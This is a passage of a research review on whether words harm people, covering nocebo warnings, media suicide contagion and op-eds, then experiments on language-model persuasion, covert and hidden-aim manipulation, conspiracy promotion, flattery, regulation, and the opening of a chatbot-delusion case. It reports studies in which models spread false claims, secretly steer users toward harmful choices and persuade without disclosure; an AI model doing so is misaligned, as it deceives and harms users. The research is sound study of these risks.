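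Most of the nocebo effects in the review by Church and colleagues appeared in patients' reports of their symptoms rather than in physical measurements. One exception involved 17 people with asthma who smelled a harmless odour. Those who believed it was bad for asthma breathed out more nitric oxide, a sign of inflamed airways, but their lung function didn't get significantly worse. So a few words can probably affect the body directly, although the effect here was slight.

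#### Harsh words and gentle ones

If wording were very important, a procedure should hurt more after a blunt warning than after a neutral statement. Schmutz, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Effect of hypnotic communication on pain during arterial blood gas standardized procedures*, with 216 patients in a Swiss emergency department who needed blood taken from an artery, which usually hurts more than taking it from a vein. The doctors followed one of three scripts. In the harsh script, they used phrases such as "This is going to hurt". In the neutral script, they said "I am taking the sample". In the third, they tried to distract patients with odd questions, such as whether their car still went to the shops.

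Patients who heard the harsh script rated their pain 0.09 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than those who heard the neutral one. The harsh script is unlikely to raise pain by more than about three quarters of a point. The odd questions lowered pain by about one point compared with the neutral script, less than the 1.5 points the researchers had considered worthwhile.

The patients probably expected a needle to hurt whatever the doctor said, and 44% had been through the procedure before. But the men taking "X compound" did not know it might affect their sex lives until somebody told them. This suggests that a warning does harm mainly by creating an expectation, and that harsher words add little to one the patient already has.

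Stating the same risk more gently sometimes helps. *Optimized communication during risk disclosure to reduce nocebo headache after lumbar puncture* cites an experiment with virtual reality headsets, which make some people queasy. People who heard that 7 in 10 users would not feel nausea felt less of it than people who heard that 3 in 10 would. But the difference between such phrasings is easy to miss. In *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, people with nothing else to think about perceived the phrasings differently, but people who encountered them during a pain experiment mostly didn't. Many of those in the pain experiment were concentrating on how much pain they could stand.

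#### A health scare in New Zealand

In 2007 the maker of Eltroxin, a thyroid medicine, changed the colour, size and taste of its tablets but not the active ingredient. According to Colloca, New Zealand had received 14 reports of side effects from the drug in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months. That is about 2,000 times as many per year.

No single sentence caused this, since patients could see and taste that their tablets were different, and newspapers and television kept repeating other patients' complaints. The reports were voluntary, so some of the increase must have come from people reporting tiredness or headaches that they would previously have attributed to age or a bad week. The episode is good evidence that an alarming idea can spread through a population, though it is hard to estimate from these reports how many people the idea made ill.

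### An argument against free will

People who receive a nocebo warning learn which symptom to expect. A philosophical argument contains no predictions about its reader, so it is a better test of whether an idea can do harm by itself.

Vohs and Schooler (2008), in *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, had students read one of two passages from a book by the biologist Francis Crick. In one, Crick argued that free will is an illusion, and the other didn't discuss free will. The students then worked through 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make the answer to each problem appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it. Letting the answer appear counted as cheating.

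The students who had read the argument against free will cheated on an average of 14.00 problems, and the others on 9.67, according to figures in Why Evolution Is True's *Does eroding belief in free will cause cheating?* (2013). That is a difference of almost one standard deviation. In a second experiment, students who had read statements denying free will paid themselves more for a test they marked in private.

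If reading a sober argument for a few minutes could make people cheat, that argument would be one of the most powerful short texts anyone has tested. It would have made the reader behave worse, though cheating mostly harms other people. But the first experiment had only 30 students, and a sample that small gives a significant result only if the measured effect is very large.

The result hasn't been replicated. Why Evolution Is True reports an early replication attempt by the psychologist Rolf Zwaan, in which readers of the argument cheated slightly less than the control group (4.53 against 5.97), a difference that could easily be chance. Another team found no effect on cheating in 2015. Crick's prose may have been too hard for many readers to follow, so Buttrick and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, tested both the original materials and a revised version with an easier text and a better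 measure of belief in free will. With 621 participants, neither version had a noticeable effect on cheating, or even on belief in free will.

FORRT's *The Value of Believing in Free Will*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists three failed replications. Two of them overlap, because one is the experiment by Buttrick and colleagues and another is an overview of the larger project that included it. *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences* (Genschow, Cracco and colleagues, 2022) gives further evidence against the original finding. It combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts and other methods meant to weaken belief in free will lowered it by about 0.29 standard deviations. After allowing for small samples and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, the researchers found little evidence that this changed how people behaved.

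So arguments of this sort can slightly shift an abstract belief, but the belief seems to have little influence on whether people cheat. This fits everyday experience, since philosophers who deny free will don't seem to have a reputation for stealing. If the argument caused a personal crisis in a rare reader, it would hardly affect the average, and an arithmetic test is a poor way to detect such a crisis.

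### News and fiction about suicide

Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774) ends with the hero's suicide, and several authorities banned it because they feared that readers were imitating him. Researchers now use the term "Werther effect" for a rise in suicides after news or fiction about suicide.

In a 2020 meta-analysis in the *BMJ*, Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that suicides rose by about 13% in the weeks after the media reported that a celebrity had died by suicide. The true average is probably between 8% and 18%. When the reports included the method, deaths by that method rose by about 30%. General reporting on suicide, including articles about prevention and about people who aren't famous, was not clearly associated with the number of deaths.

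A rise of this size means many deaths but involves a very small share of the audience. After the actor Robin Williams died in August 2014, the United States had about 1,800 more suicides by the end of the year than expected from earlier trends, according to a 2018 analysis by David Fink and colleagues. That is roughly six for every million Americans, nearly all of whom must have heard the news. Most people who die by suicide had serious troubles beforehand. The coverage may have made suicide more thinkable for a few people already close to acting.

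These studies are observational, because nobody can randomly assign countries to hear of a celebrity's death. Researchers compare the number of suicides after the news with the number expected, but something else may have changed in the same weeks. They usually can't tell whether the people who died had read or watched any of the coverage, and they can't easily separate the effect of the words from the effect of the event, since some admirers would grieve however gently a newspaper broke the news. Suicides rise more when reports include the method, which is some evidence that the reporting itself matters. There is also some evidence from Austria, where one kind of suicide that newspapers had been covering dramatically became far less common within months of journalists adopting guidelines in 1987.

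Even if the whole effect is real, it isn't the effect of one text, because people see the story of a famous person's death many times, in headlines, broadcasts and friends' messages.

#### Stories that may protect

Some news coverage seems to reduce suicides. In a 2010 study of Austrian newspapers, Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues found that fewer suicides followed articles about people who had considered suicide and found another way to cope. They named this the Papageno effect, after the character in Mozart's *The Magic Flute* whom three boys talk out of killing himself. That study was also observational, but researchers can ethically run randomised trials of hopeful stories. In a 2022 meta-analysis of such trials, stories of hope and recovery slightly reduced suicidal thoughts among vulnerable readers and viewers, but the trials were far too small to measure an effect on deaths.

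A 2017 song by the rapper Logic gives some idea of what might happen on a larger scale. It is named after the telephone number of an American suicide prevention line, and in it a caller decides to live. Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues estimated that in the 34 days when the song received the most attention, the line took about 10,000 more calls than expected and there were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5%. The estimate for deaths is uncertain because suicides vary from month to month for many reasons.

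The evidence on harmful fiction is just as uncertain. Suicides among young Americans rose after the television drama *13 Reasons Why* appeared in the spring of 2017, and two teams attributed the rise to the series. Daniel Romer reanalysed the data from one of these studies, accounting for the rise in youth suicide that was already under way. He found no clear effect on girls, who were supposedly most at risk because the main character is a girl. Among boys, the increase seemed to have begun the month before the series came out.

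The protective findings weaken the case for treating suicide as a topic too dangerous to mention. The effect of a story seems to depend on whether a vulnerable person finds in it a reason to die or a way to go on. This is also relevant to the suicides that families have linked to conversations with chatbots, in which the chatbot responds to one person and can do so for months.

### Ordinary newspaper arguments

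Most persuasive texts aren't meant to upset anybody. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) measured how much reading a single op-ed (a newspaper opinion piece, usually by someone outside the paper's staff) changes people's opinions. They recruited 3,567 people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, and randomly assigned them to read one of five real op-eds or none. All five took libertarian positions, such as replacing the American income tax with a flat tax.

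Immediately after reading, readers had moved 0.43 to 0.92 points towards the author's position on a seven-point scale, equivalent to about 7 to 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Agreement was defined so that exactly half of the control group agreed with the author, and about 70% of readers did. Both Democrats and Republicans moved towards the author's position, Democrats by 0.58 points and Republicans by 0.88.

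About half of the effect was gone after ten days. The researchers expected it to keep shrinking, but it was about the same after thirty days. They suggest that the op-ed at first both brought certain considerations to mind and gave readers new information, and that readers retained only the information. This would help explain why something people read once can have a lasting effect on their views, even if they don't remember a turning point.

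The researchers repeated the experiment, without the piece on climate change, with 2,169 journalists, congressional staff, academics and other professionals. These readers were harder to persuade, but the share who agreed with the author still rose by about 12 percentage points.

Readers of one op-ed barely changed their views on the subjects of the others, so the arguments themselves probably persuaded them. The figures may still be an upper limit. Participants were given a whole op-ed to read, whereas newspaper readers skip authors they dislike and often see a reply. Two of the researchers also worked at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that paid the participants and employed writers of four of the five op-eds, although it had agreed to publication whatever the results.

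Coppock and colleagues measured opinions and didn't look for distress, so their experiment shows persuasion but not harm. Its closest evidence of harm comes from the op-ed on climate change, which criticized "alarmist claims about the climate" and moved readers 0.43 points away from calling climate change a crisis and towards calling it no problem at all. If a false belief is a harm, the op-ed probably harmed some readers slightly without their feeling it. That harm probably lasted longer than the harm a doctor's warning does to most patients.

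### Common harms and grave ones

The harms in these studies are either fairly common or grave, but never both. A doctor's warning of a specific symptom may affect one listener in four, but the symptom is usually temporary. Deaths after a celebrity's suicide are much rarer, at a few per million people. They follow weeks of coverage and mostly involve people who were already at risk. Researchers have not found a text like Cherniak's Riddle in any experiment.

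Some kinds of people are also more likely than others to be affected by a warning. Colloca found that about 8% of healthy participants and 12% of those with chronic pain reported more pain after a treatment they had been led to expect would help. These people were more afraid of pain, more distressed, and more inclined to imagine the worst. In the studies Church and colleagues reviewed, age and sex rarely predicted who would respond badly, but beliefs about medicines and a tendency to worry about bodily sensations did so more often.

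Experiments could easily miss a text that gravely harms very few readers. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 10,000 readers died would rule out only death rates above about 300 in a million. Yet if a passage led six in every million readers to kill themselves, and a hundred million people read it, about 600 would die. Researchers would have to look for harm that rare in population figures, which can't prove what caused it.

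### The belief that words harm

People disagree about how dangerous words are. Samuel Pratt and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure these beliefs, *The Words Can Harm Scale*, and tested it on 956 American adults. It has ten statements, such as "I could be left emotionally scarred by something I read", and people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 100. People who agreed more strongly with one statement tended to agree more strongly with the others, and people gave similar answers two weeks later (a correlation of 0.80). The scale therefore reliably measures how harmful people believe words can be, but it doesn't measure whether words actually harm them.

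Younger people, women, non-white people and liberals scored higher on average. Dolan (2026), in *Belief in the harmfulness of speech is linked to both progressive ideology*, reports that scores correlated most strongly with support for censorship by institutions (0.52). High scorers also had worse mental health. People whose answers indicated moderately severe depression scored about seven points higher than the rest.

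Pratt told Dolan that the study can't explain this link. People who have often been the target of abuse may have learned from experience that words hurt. Or the belief itself may do damage by leading people to interpret remarks more negatively, something like a nocebo effect. Both could be true. Depression might also lead people to see themselves as more fragile than they are.

Experiments on trigger warnings, which tell readers that a text may distress them, come close to testing the nocebo explanation. In 2018 three of Pratt's co-authors had people read literary passages, some of them violent, with or without such a warning. The warning increased anxiety after the distressing passages only among people who believed that words can harm. This suggested that expecting harm had made them more anxious, but later experiments don't support a general effect of this kind. A 2023 meta-analysis by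 Victoria Bridgland and two of the same researchers found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand and had no clear effect on how much the material upset them.

The belief that words can do lasting harm probably affects first-person accounts. Someone who holds it will more readily blame a remark for a bad year than someone who dismisses it, even if the remark affected them equally. Anyone collecting such accounts could include the ten statements and compare how high and low scorers explain similar events.

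## Experiments on persuasion by language models

The human-written op-eds that Coppock, Ekins and Kirby tested moved readers by about 7 to 15 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Language models can now write messages in seconds that are nearly as persuasive, and they persuade more when the reader can reply. It is also easier to find out why these messages work, because a researcher can give a model new instructions and have it talk to another thousand people the same afternoon.

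### The largest experiment

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 adults in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They tested 19 models on 707 political statements about subjects such as health care, immigration and housing. A typical participant went through these steps:

1. The participant rates their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100.
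2. A model argues for a particular position in a written conversation of two to ten exchanges, using one of eight strategies chosen at random.
3. The participant rates the statement again.

The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes, although participants could stop after two and still get paid. The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 points.

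Some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the model. In figures from a later manuscript of *Levers*, GPT-4o's message moved readers 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them 2.94 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved readers 6.9 points, and a conversation added 3.60. The message therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation, somewhat less than the 79% in the experiment on conspiracy theories. The additional effect of conversation may not come from replying to the reader, because nine minutes of conversation also contains far more argument than 200 words. Argyle (2025) found that neither interaction nor customised messages were much more persuasive than one generic message.

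A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained, so a nine-point shift from a conversation would shrink to three or four points. The effect of the op-eds declined slightly more slowly, with about half remaining.

### What made the models more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied which changes to a model would make it more persuasive, and in most conditions they tested one such change.

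| Change | Gain, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in the model's initial training | 1.59 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025, not August 2024 | 3.50 |
| Picking the most promising of several drafts (openly available models) | 2.32 |
| Picking the most promising of several drafts (commercial models) | 0.63 |
| Further training on successful conversations | 0.26 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
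| Giving the model personal information about the participant | 0.43 |

The gain from training on successful conversations could easily be due to chance. The two versions of GPT-4o were probably about the same size, so the difference in their persuasiveness must come mostly from how OpenAI trained the model after the initial stage. That difference is larger than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computation (3.19 points). A company could therefore make its chatbot noticeably more persuasive in a routine update, perhaps without meaning to.

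The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model then wrote 12 or 20 drafts, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect. Picking among drafts this way is a small version of the search through many texts described earlier. This method raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%. The persuasiveness of one model small enough to run on a laptop rose from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

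If the predictions were perfect and the drafts' effects followed a bell curve, the best of 12 would be about 1.6 standard deviations above average. The commercial models gained only 0.63 points. Either their drafts had much the same effect, or the predictor failed to separate strong drafts from weak ones. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that commercial models write more consistent drafts, which leaves less variation to select from. They also think a search across different strategies would do better, since all the drafts for a given conversation followed the same strategy. But so far there is no sign of a rare draft that works far better than the rest.

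Some models received the participant's initial rating and their reasons for it. Others were also trained on, or given, details such as age, gender and party. None of these methods added more than one point on average. Personalisation can only help if different people respond to different arguments, so the small gain suggests that most people respond to political arguments in similar ways. This is only limited evidence against the idea that a model could write a devastating sentence for one particular reader, because even models without this information could adapt to the participant's replies, and a person's age and party don't reveal what they are most ashamed of.

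#### Many claims, some of them false

The most successful of the eight strategies was to give the participant a lot of facts and evidence. It moved people 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Two strategies that psychologists have recommended did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own moral values, and the other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about the listener's experiences and listens without judging.

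The researchers counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Strategies that produced more claims were more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasive effect. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in that effect. This is a correlation between conditions, and a strategy that produces more claims may also change the tone or length of a conversation. But it is consistent with the conspiracy experiment, in which banning facts removed about two thirds of the effect.

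Another model with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It judged 81% of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o followed the instruction to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In one of the three studies, the same instruction reduced GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56%.

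The evidence suggests that the false claims weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Conditions with more false claims weren't more persuasive either, once the analysis allowed for the total number of claims. The false claims probably appeared because a model that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes runs out of good ones.

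When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues combined the most effective model, instructions and training, they estimated an average effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed with the statement. With this combination, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

### Contests with expert human persuaders

Those results don't show whether a skilled human could do as well. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared recent models from several companies with groups of people with increasing levels of expertise, over 18,978 conversations. Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament and champion debaters could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters also chose the issues and averaged eight hours of paid preparation.

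| Persuaders | Average effect, in points | Lead of the AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could talk with the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 54% more checkable claims, but their improvement in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance. No individual in the first two studies outperformed the AI by more than chance would explain.

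Speed seems to account for most of the AI's lead. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made a model write short replies and wait as long as a human would, it was exactly as persuasive as the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Because the restriction changed speed, length and the number of claims together, the study doesn't show which of them matters most. But the result is fairly good evidence against the idea that these models use some form of words that humans don't know about.

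The human persuaders also differed surprisingly little from each other. Across the groups, the standard deviation of individual skill was only about 0.7 points, a small fraction of the effect most of them had. But every persuader, whether a debating champion or a shop assistant, was a stranger, so this result doesn't rule out that the speaker matters more than the words when the speaker is someone close, such as a mother.

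The AI also affected behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The canvassers wrote to participants, which is presumably not how they usually raise money.

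Success at changing opinions may not predict success at changing behaviour, though. *Levers* measured only opinions, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both. According to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the 2026 study found that the two effects can be uncorrelated and that conversations full of information are less effective at getting people to act.

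In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, five to ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. A two-point shift that lasts most of a year is small, but impressive for a 14-minute conversation. The people in the last two rows of the table had no detectable lasting effect either, so the fading was not specific to the AI.

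Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with whether they thought the other side had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones.

### Comparisons with political advertising

Professional advertisements are another useful standard, since campaigns spend a great deal on them. In August 2025, Chen, Kalla and Le had Americans either watch a real advertisement or talk with one of four models (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). The advertisement argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. It increased support for this by 13.5 percentage points, while the models increased it by 20.3 on average, ranging from 18.8 for Grok 4 to 22.4 for Claude Sonnet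 4.

These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they can't be compared with the averages in *Levers*. The comparison between the ad and the conversations was also uneven, because the ad lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the median conversation ran to seven exchanges and 614 words from the model. The ad may well have been more persuasive per minute. That would matter to a campaign, because it can show an ad to people who would never agree to a conversation.

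A second comparison, on raising the minimum wage, is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page. Chen and colleagues instead used the result of an earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two samples. On that basis, an ad against the increase had an effect of 5.9 points, and the models had an effect of 13.6 points.

They also tested the instruction that had done best in *Levers*, which was to rely on information, and it made no difference overall. It made three of the models slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. Filling a conversation with claims is evidently not the best approach for every model, even if it usually works.

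Language models have also influenced voters during real election campaigns, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025). Models moved supporters of Donald Trump almost four points towards Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, and moved opposition supporters in Canada and Poland by up to ten points. David Rand, one of the researchers, pointed out that voting intentions are not the same as votes. The effect may have been smaller in the United States because voters there already knew a lot about both candidates.

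Telling people that an AI wrote a message doesn't seem to make it less persuasive. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about policies such as importing drugs and paying college athletes. Their support shifted by nearly ten points whether the label named an AI, the label named a human expert, or there was no label. More than 90% of those who saw a label believed it.

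### Persuasion outside a paid survey

In all of these experiments, people agreed to discuss a political question and then did so for pay. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

- **Covert persuasion.** For eight weeks, people used a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally.
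- **One open conversation.** People used an ordinary chatbot, then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.
- **Control.** People used an ordinary chatbot.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a question with two possible answers, these are shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points.

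The most likely explanation is that people rarely talk to a chatbot about economic policy. The covert chatbot could argue for its side only when a conversation allowed it, so users may have seen only a few minutes of argument in two months. If so, the experiment shows that this kind of persuasion seldom has an opportunity to work, and is weaker evidence about its effect when it does. The writing assistants that secretly favoured one side shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in a single sitting, when everyone was already writing about the subject. A chatbot might also have more opportunities to persuade users on topics they bring up every day, such as their marriage or their health.

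Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Tadepalli (2026) made a similar case in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, posted on LessWrong a week before their study appeared. He argued that campaigns and intelligence agencies can all use these models, yet there is no evidence that they have changed minds on a large scale in the real world. That is a reasonable argument against enormous effects but a weaker one against modest effects, since a shift of one or two points in an election would be very hard to trace to chatbots.

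The evidence is less clear on whether an ordinary chatbot persuades people without being told to. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models had no detectable effect on opinions when they only gave information, but did when the researchers told them to argue for a side. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the UK talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. People moved towards saying that it has not gone far enough, even when the model had no instructions about which side to take. The results may differ because of the topic, or because ten minutes of talk about one question is a lot more than most people have with a chatbot.

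In the same experiment, flattery was nearly universal and affected how people felt about the conversation, but it was not associated with changes of opinion. This matters for anyone who relies on first-person accounts, because people may remember best the conversation they enjoyed most, whether or not it changed what they think.

#### An audit of everyday conversations

*Levers* and its successors told models to persuade. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for any. They took 40 questions from four Reddit forums, on marketing, politics, mental health and simple explanations of how things work. From these they simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, some with instructions to be persuasive and some without. A program played the user in 15 styles, such as asking for advice, arguing or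 venting. Another model marked which of 40 persuasive techniques appeared in each reply.

Language models that had not been told to persuade used at least one persuasion technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. Of 372 popular human comments on the same questions, 63.4% contained at least one. Appeals to logic appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies and 22.6% of the human comments. People made more use of negative emotions and their own experience, and only people used threats. In conversations about mental health, the models' most common technique was encouragement, which appeared in 53.1% of replies.

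These figures are less alarming than they sound. The list counts giving a reason as an appeal to logic, so a helpful answer to almost any question will contain a technique. Longer replies also have more room for one. No real users took part, so the audit didn't measure anyone's beliefs. Poungpeth and colleagues warn that finding a technique doesn't mean the message persuades. When they told the models to be persuasive, the models appealed to logic more and invited the user to reflect much less often, in only 3.7% of replies. That change may be a better warning sign than the total number of techniques.

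### False beliefs and bad choices

Changing someone's mind about the minimum wage doesn't ordinarily harm them. Experiments in which the model argues for something false or against the person's interests are a better test of whether persuasion causes harm.

Thomas Costello, Kellin Pelrine and colleagues reversed the conspiracy experiment in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for it or against it. A version without the usual safeguards raised belief when arguing for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when arguing against it. The ordinary version promoted the theories almost as effectively. Participants rated the model more favourably when it argued for the theory. If a false belief is a harm, this is one of the clearest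 demonstrations that a model can cause it.

Encouragingly, a second conversation that corrected the first undid the new beliefs, and a model told to use only accurate information was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. The second result is consistent with *Levers*, where inventing facts didn't help, because most political questions have true facts on both sides and a model can argue for either without lying. Few true facts support a conspiracy theory such as the claim that the moon landings were fake.

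*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes two related experiments. Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that misleading explanations by an AI were more persuasive than accurate ones. Sahand Sabour and colleagues gave 233 participants hypothetical decisions about money or emotional problems. Some had a neutral assistant, and others had one with a hidden aim of steering them towards a harmful option. In the financial decisions, 62% of those with the manipulative assistant moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were 42% and 13%. These differences are large, but people may take more care when their own money or friendships are at stake.

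Wu and colleagues also ran their own experiment, with 304 participants, on how an answer's detail and tone affect persuasion. Participants changed their beliefs most after detailed answers in a moderately confident tone. Very confident answers still changed people's beliefs, but were less likely to make them switch sides. A dangerous text might therefore read like a careful reference book.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), from Google DeepMind, is the largest study aimed directly at harmful manipulation. It tested a model on about 10,000 people in the UK, the United States and India, in conversations about public policy, finance and health. The model used manipulative techniques when the researchers told it to, and it changed what people believed and did in the experiment. The results varied by topic and country, so a model that seems harmless on one topic may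 not be harmless on another. The model wasn't consistently more successful when it used manipulative techniques more often, which is another reason to be cautious about interpreting a count like the one in *Spontaneous Persuasion*.

A model could also harm people's ability to reason while telling them the truth. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real, with a chatbot that supplied evidence. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% while they used it, but when they judged new items alone, they did 15.3% worse in the fourth week than at the start. They may have come to rely on the chatbot, which would be mild damage to their ability to reason. However, all 67 used it, so boredom or harder items could also explain the decline.

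*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI could also make people less sure of their political beliefs for up to 21 days, but not more sure. Such a loss of confidence would be an improvement for someone who was too certain to begin with.

### Legal and company definitions

Philosophers disagree about where persuasion ends and manipulation begins, but lawmakers and companies have had to write definitions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, draws the line between giving people reasons and deceiving them. By that test, a single conversation in *Levers* could be both persuasion and manipulation, because the model gave reasons and many of them were false.

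The EU's AI Act, whose prohibitions have applied since February 2025, sets several conditions. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if all of the following are true:

- The technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- They take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
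- The decision causes significant harm to them or others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can protect a single person, but only if the AI affects a decision that person makes. If a chatbot told a lonely man something so cruel that he was miserable for a year but did nothing differently, he would have suffered serious harm, but this part of the Act probably wouldn't cover it. The ban might cover Downton's joke if a machine had made it, because his victim acted on the lie by sending for her husband, although most of the harm came from shock rather than from that decision.

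The Act's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that developers of the most advanced models must assess. It focuses on manipulation that distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold with a similar focus to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out when a model's abilities call for extra precautions. The threshold covers models that somebody could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, such as its policies on political campaigning.

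These company definitions suit the experiments on politics, where a small shift in many people can decide an election, but they suit the mind-altering sentence much less well. A text that destroyed one reader in a million would hardly change a population's beliefs and would score low on a test of average persuasiveness.

### Average shifts and extreme reactions

The strongest combination in *Levers* moved people 15.9 points on average, using about 22 claims. Nothing in these experiments resembles Cherniak's Riddle, and their main finding suggests the opposite, since the models became more persuasive mostly by making more claims. If each further claim adds about a third of a point, even the best extra sentence is unlikely to move the average reader much.

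An average can hide rare large effects, though. If a message moved one person in a thousand by 80 points and nobody else, the average would rise by only 0.08 points. Even the estimate for personal information in *Levers*, one of its most precise, is uncertain by about 0.2 points in each direction, so the researchers would have missed such an effect, both there and in the contest with the debaters. Among people who opposed a policy beforehand, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, but this figure doesn't show how far they moved, because a person can switch sides by moving a few points across the middle of the scale.

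Larger samples would help only if researchers recorded the right outcome. If *Levers* had asked all 76,977 participants about lasting distress and nobody had reported any, the rule of three would have given an upper limit on the rate of about one in 25,000. That limit would be useful for a few minutes of political argument, but it wouldn't apply to a model that was trying to hurt people, or to someone who talks with a chatbot for hours every night about whether life is worth living.

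## Accounts and chat records of people harmed in conversations with chatbots

In the persuasion experiments, most people spent a few minutes with a model, usually on a political question. Outside the laboratory, some people talk with chatbots for hours a day over weeks or months, about whatever is on their minds. Since 2025, many of these users or their families have reported that the conversations left the users deluded, dependent on the chatbot or suicidal.

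Journalists often call the delusions "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions, which are false beliefs held firmly whatever the evidence. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) points out that people in the reported cases mostly have delusions without the other symptoms, so "AI-associated delusions" may be a better name. Neither name is an official diagnosis. Some of these people believe they are having a spiritual awakening, some that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and some that it returns their love.

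### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter who lived near Toronto, gave *The New York Times* his entire ChatGPT conversation history, so his case is unusually well documented. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* reprints the newspaper's report.

Brooks was 47 and had no history of mental illness. He was divorced, had closed his business during the divorce, and regularly smoked cannabis. He had asked ChatGPT for recipes and advice about the divorce, and had come to trust it.

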